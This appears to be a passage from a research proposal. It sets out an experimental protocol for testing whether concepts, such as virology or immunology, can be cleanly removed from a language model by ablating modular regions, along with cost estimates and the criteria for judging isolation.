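1. Choose 20 families of five related concepts, such as virology, immunology and vaccine design. Set aside test texts that play no part in training or tuning. Fix the tolerances, for example that a removal must produce at least 90% of the reference's rise in loss, and that damage to any other concept may exceed the reference's by at most 0.02.
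2. Build models with 10, 30 and 100 regions, using three random seeds each and the same ten concepts in all of them. In one series, keep the neurons and text per concept constant. In another, keep the totals constant.
3. Remove each region alone and fill in the matrix. Test flagged entries again on new texts.
4. Remove 2,000 random regions of the same size for comparison.
5. Remove 1,000 random sets of 2 to 50 regions. Fit the regression to 800 of them and predict the other 200, adding pair terms only if single effects predict badly.
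6. For ten randomly chosen concepts, train references, run relearning tests and check facts that have a second source. Do the same for two whole families.
7. Plant invented facts in known regions of a separate model and check that the test detects them.

For one model with 100 regions, steps 3 to 5 take 3,100 ablations and 310,000 measurements. At 10,000 tokens per measurement, that is about 3 billion tokens, less than a fifth of what Roland and colleagues used to train each of their 800-million-parameter models. The references take far more compute, because each requires a full training run.

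The results should list the 400 off-diagonal entries within families separately from the 9,500 between families. If removing each concept raised the loss by 1.0 on the four others in its family and harmed nothing else, the average off-diagonal entry would be only 0.04.

The evidence for isolation would be strong if nearly all diagonal entries reached the reference level and damage stayed within the tolerance, even between concepts in the same family. The effects of removing single concepts should also predict the damage from removing whole sets, and removed concepts should return no faster than in the references. These results would have to hold for the same ten concepts whether the model had 10 regions or 100.

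Evidence against isolation would include damage throughout a row, more damage to related concepts than the references show, and joint removals that do far more harm than the effects of the individual removals predict. Rapid relearning would mean that the removal had only hidden the concept. If isolation weakens only in the series with fixed totals, the likely cause is that each concept gets a smaller share of the neurons or text, and a larger model with more data might restore isolation.
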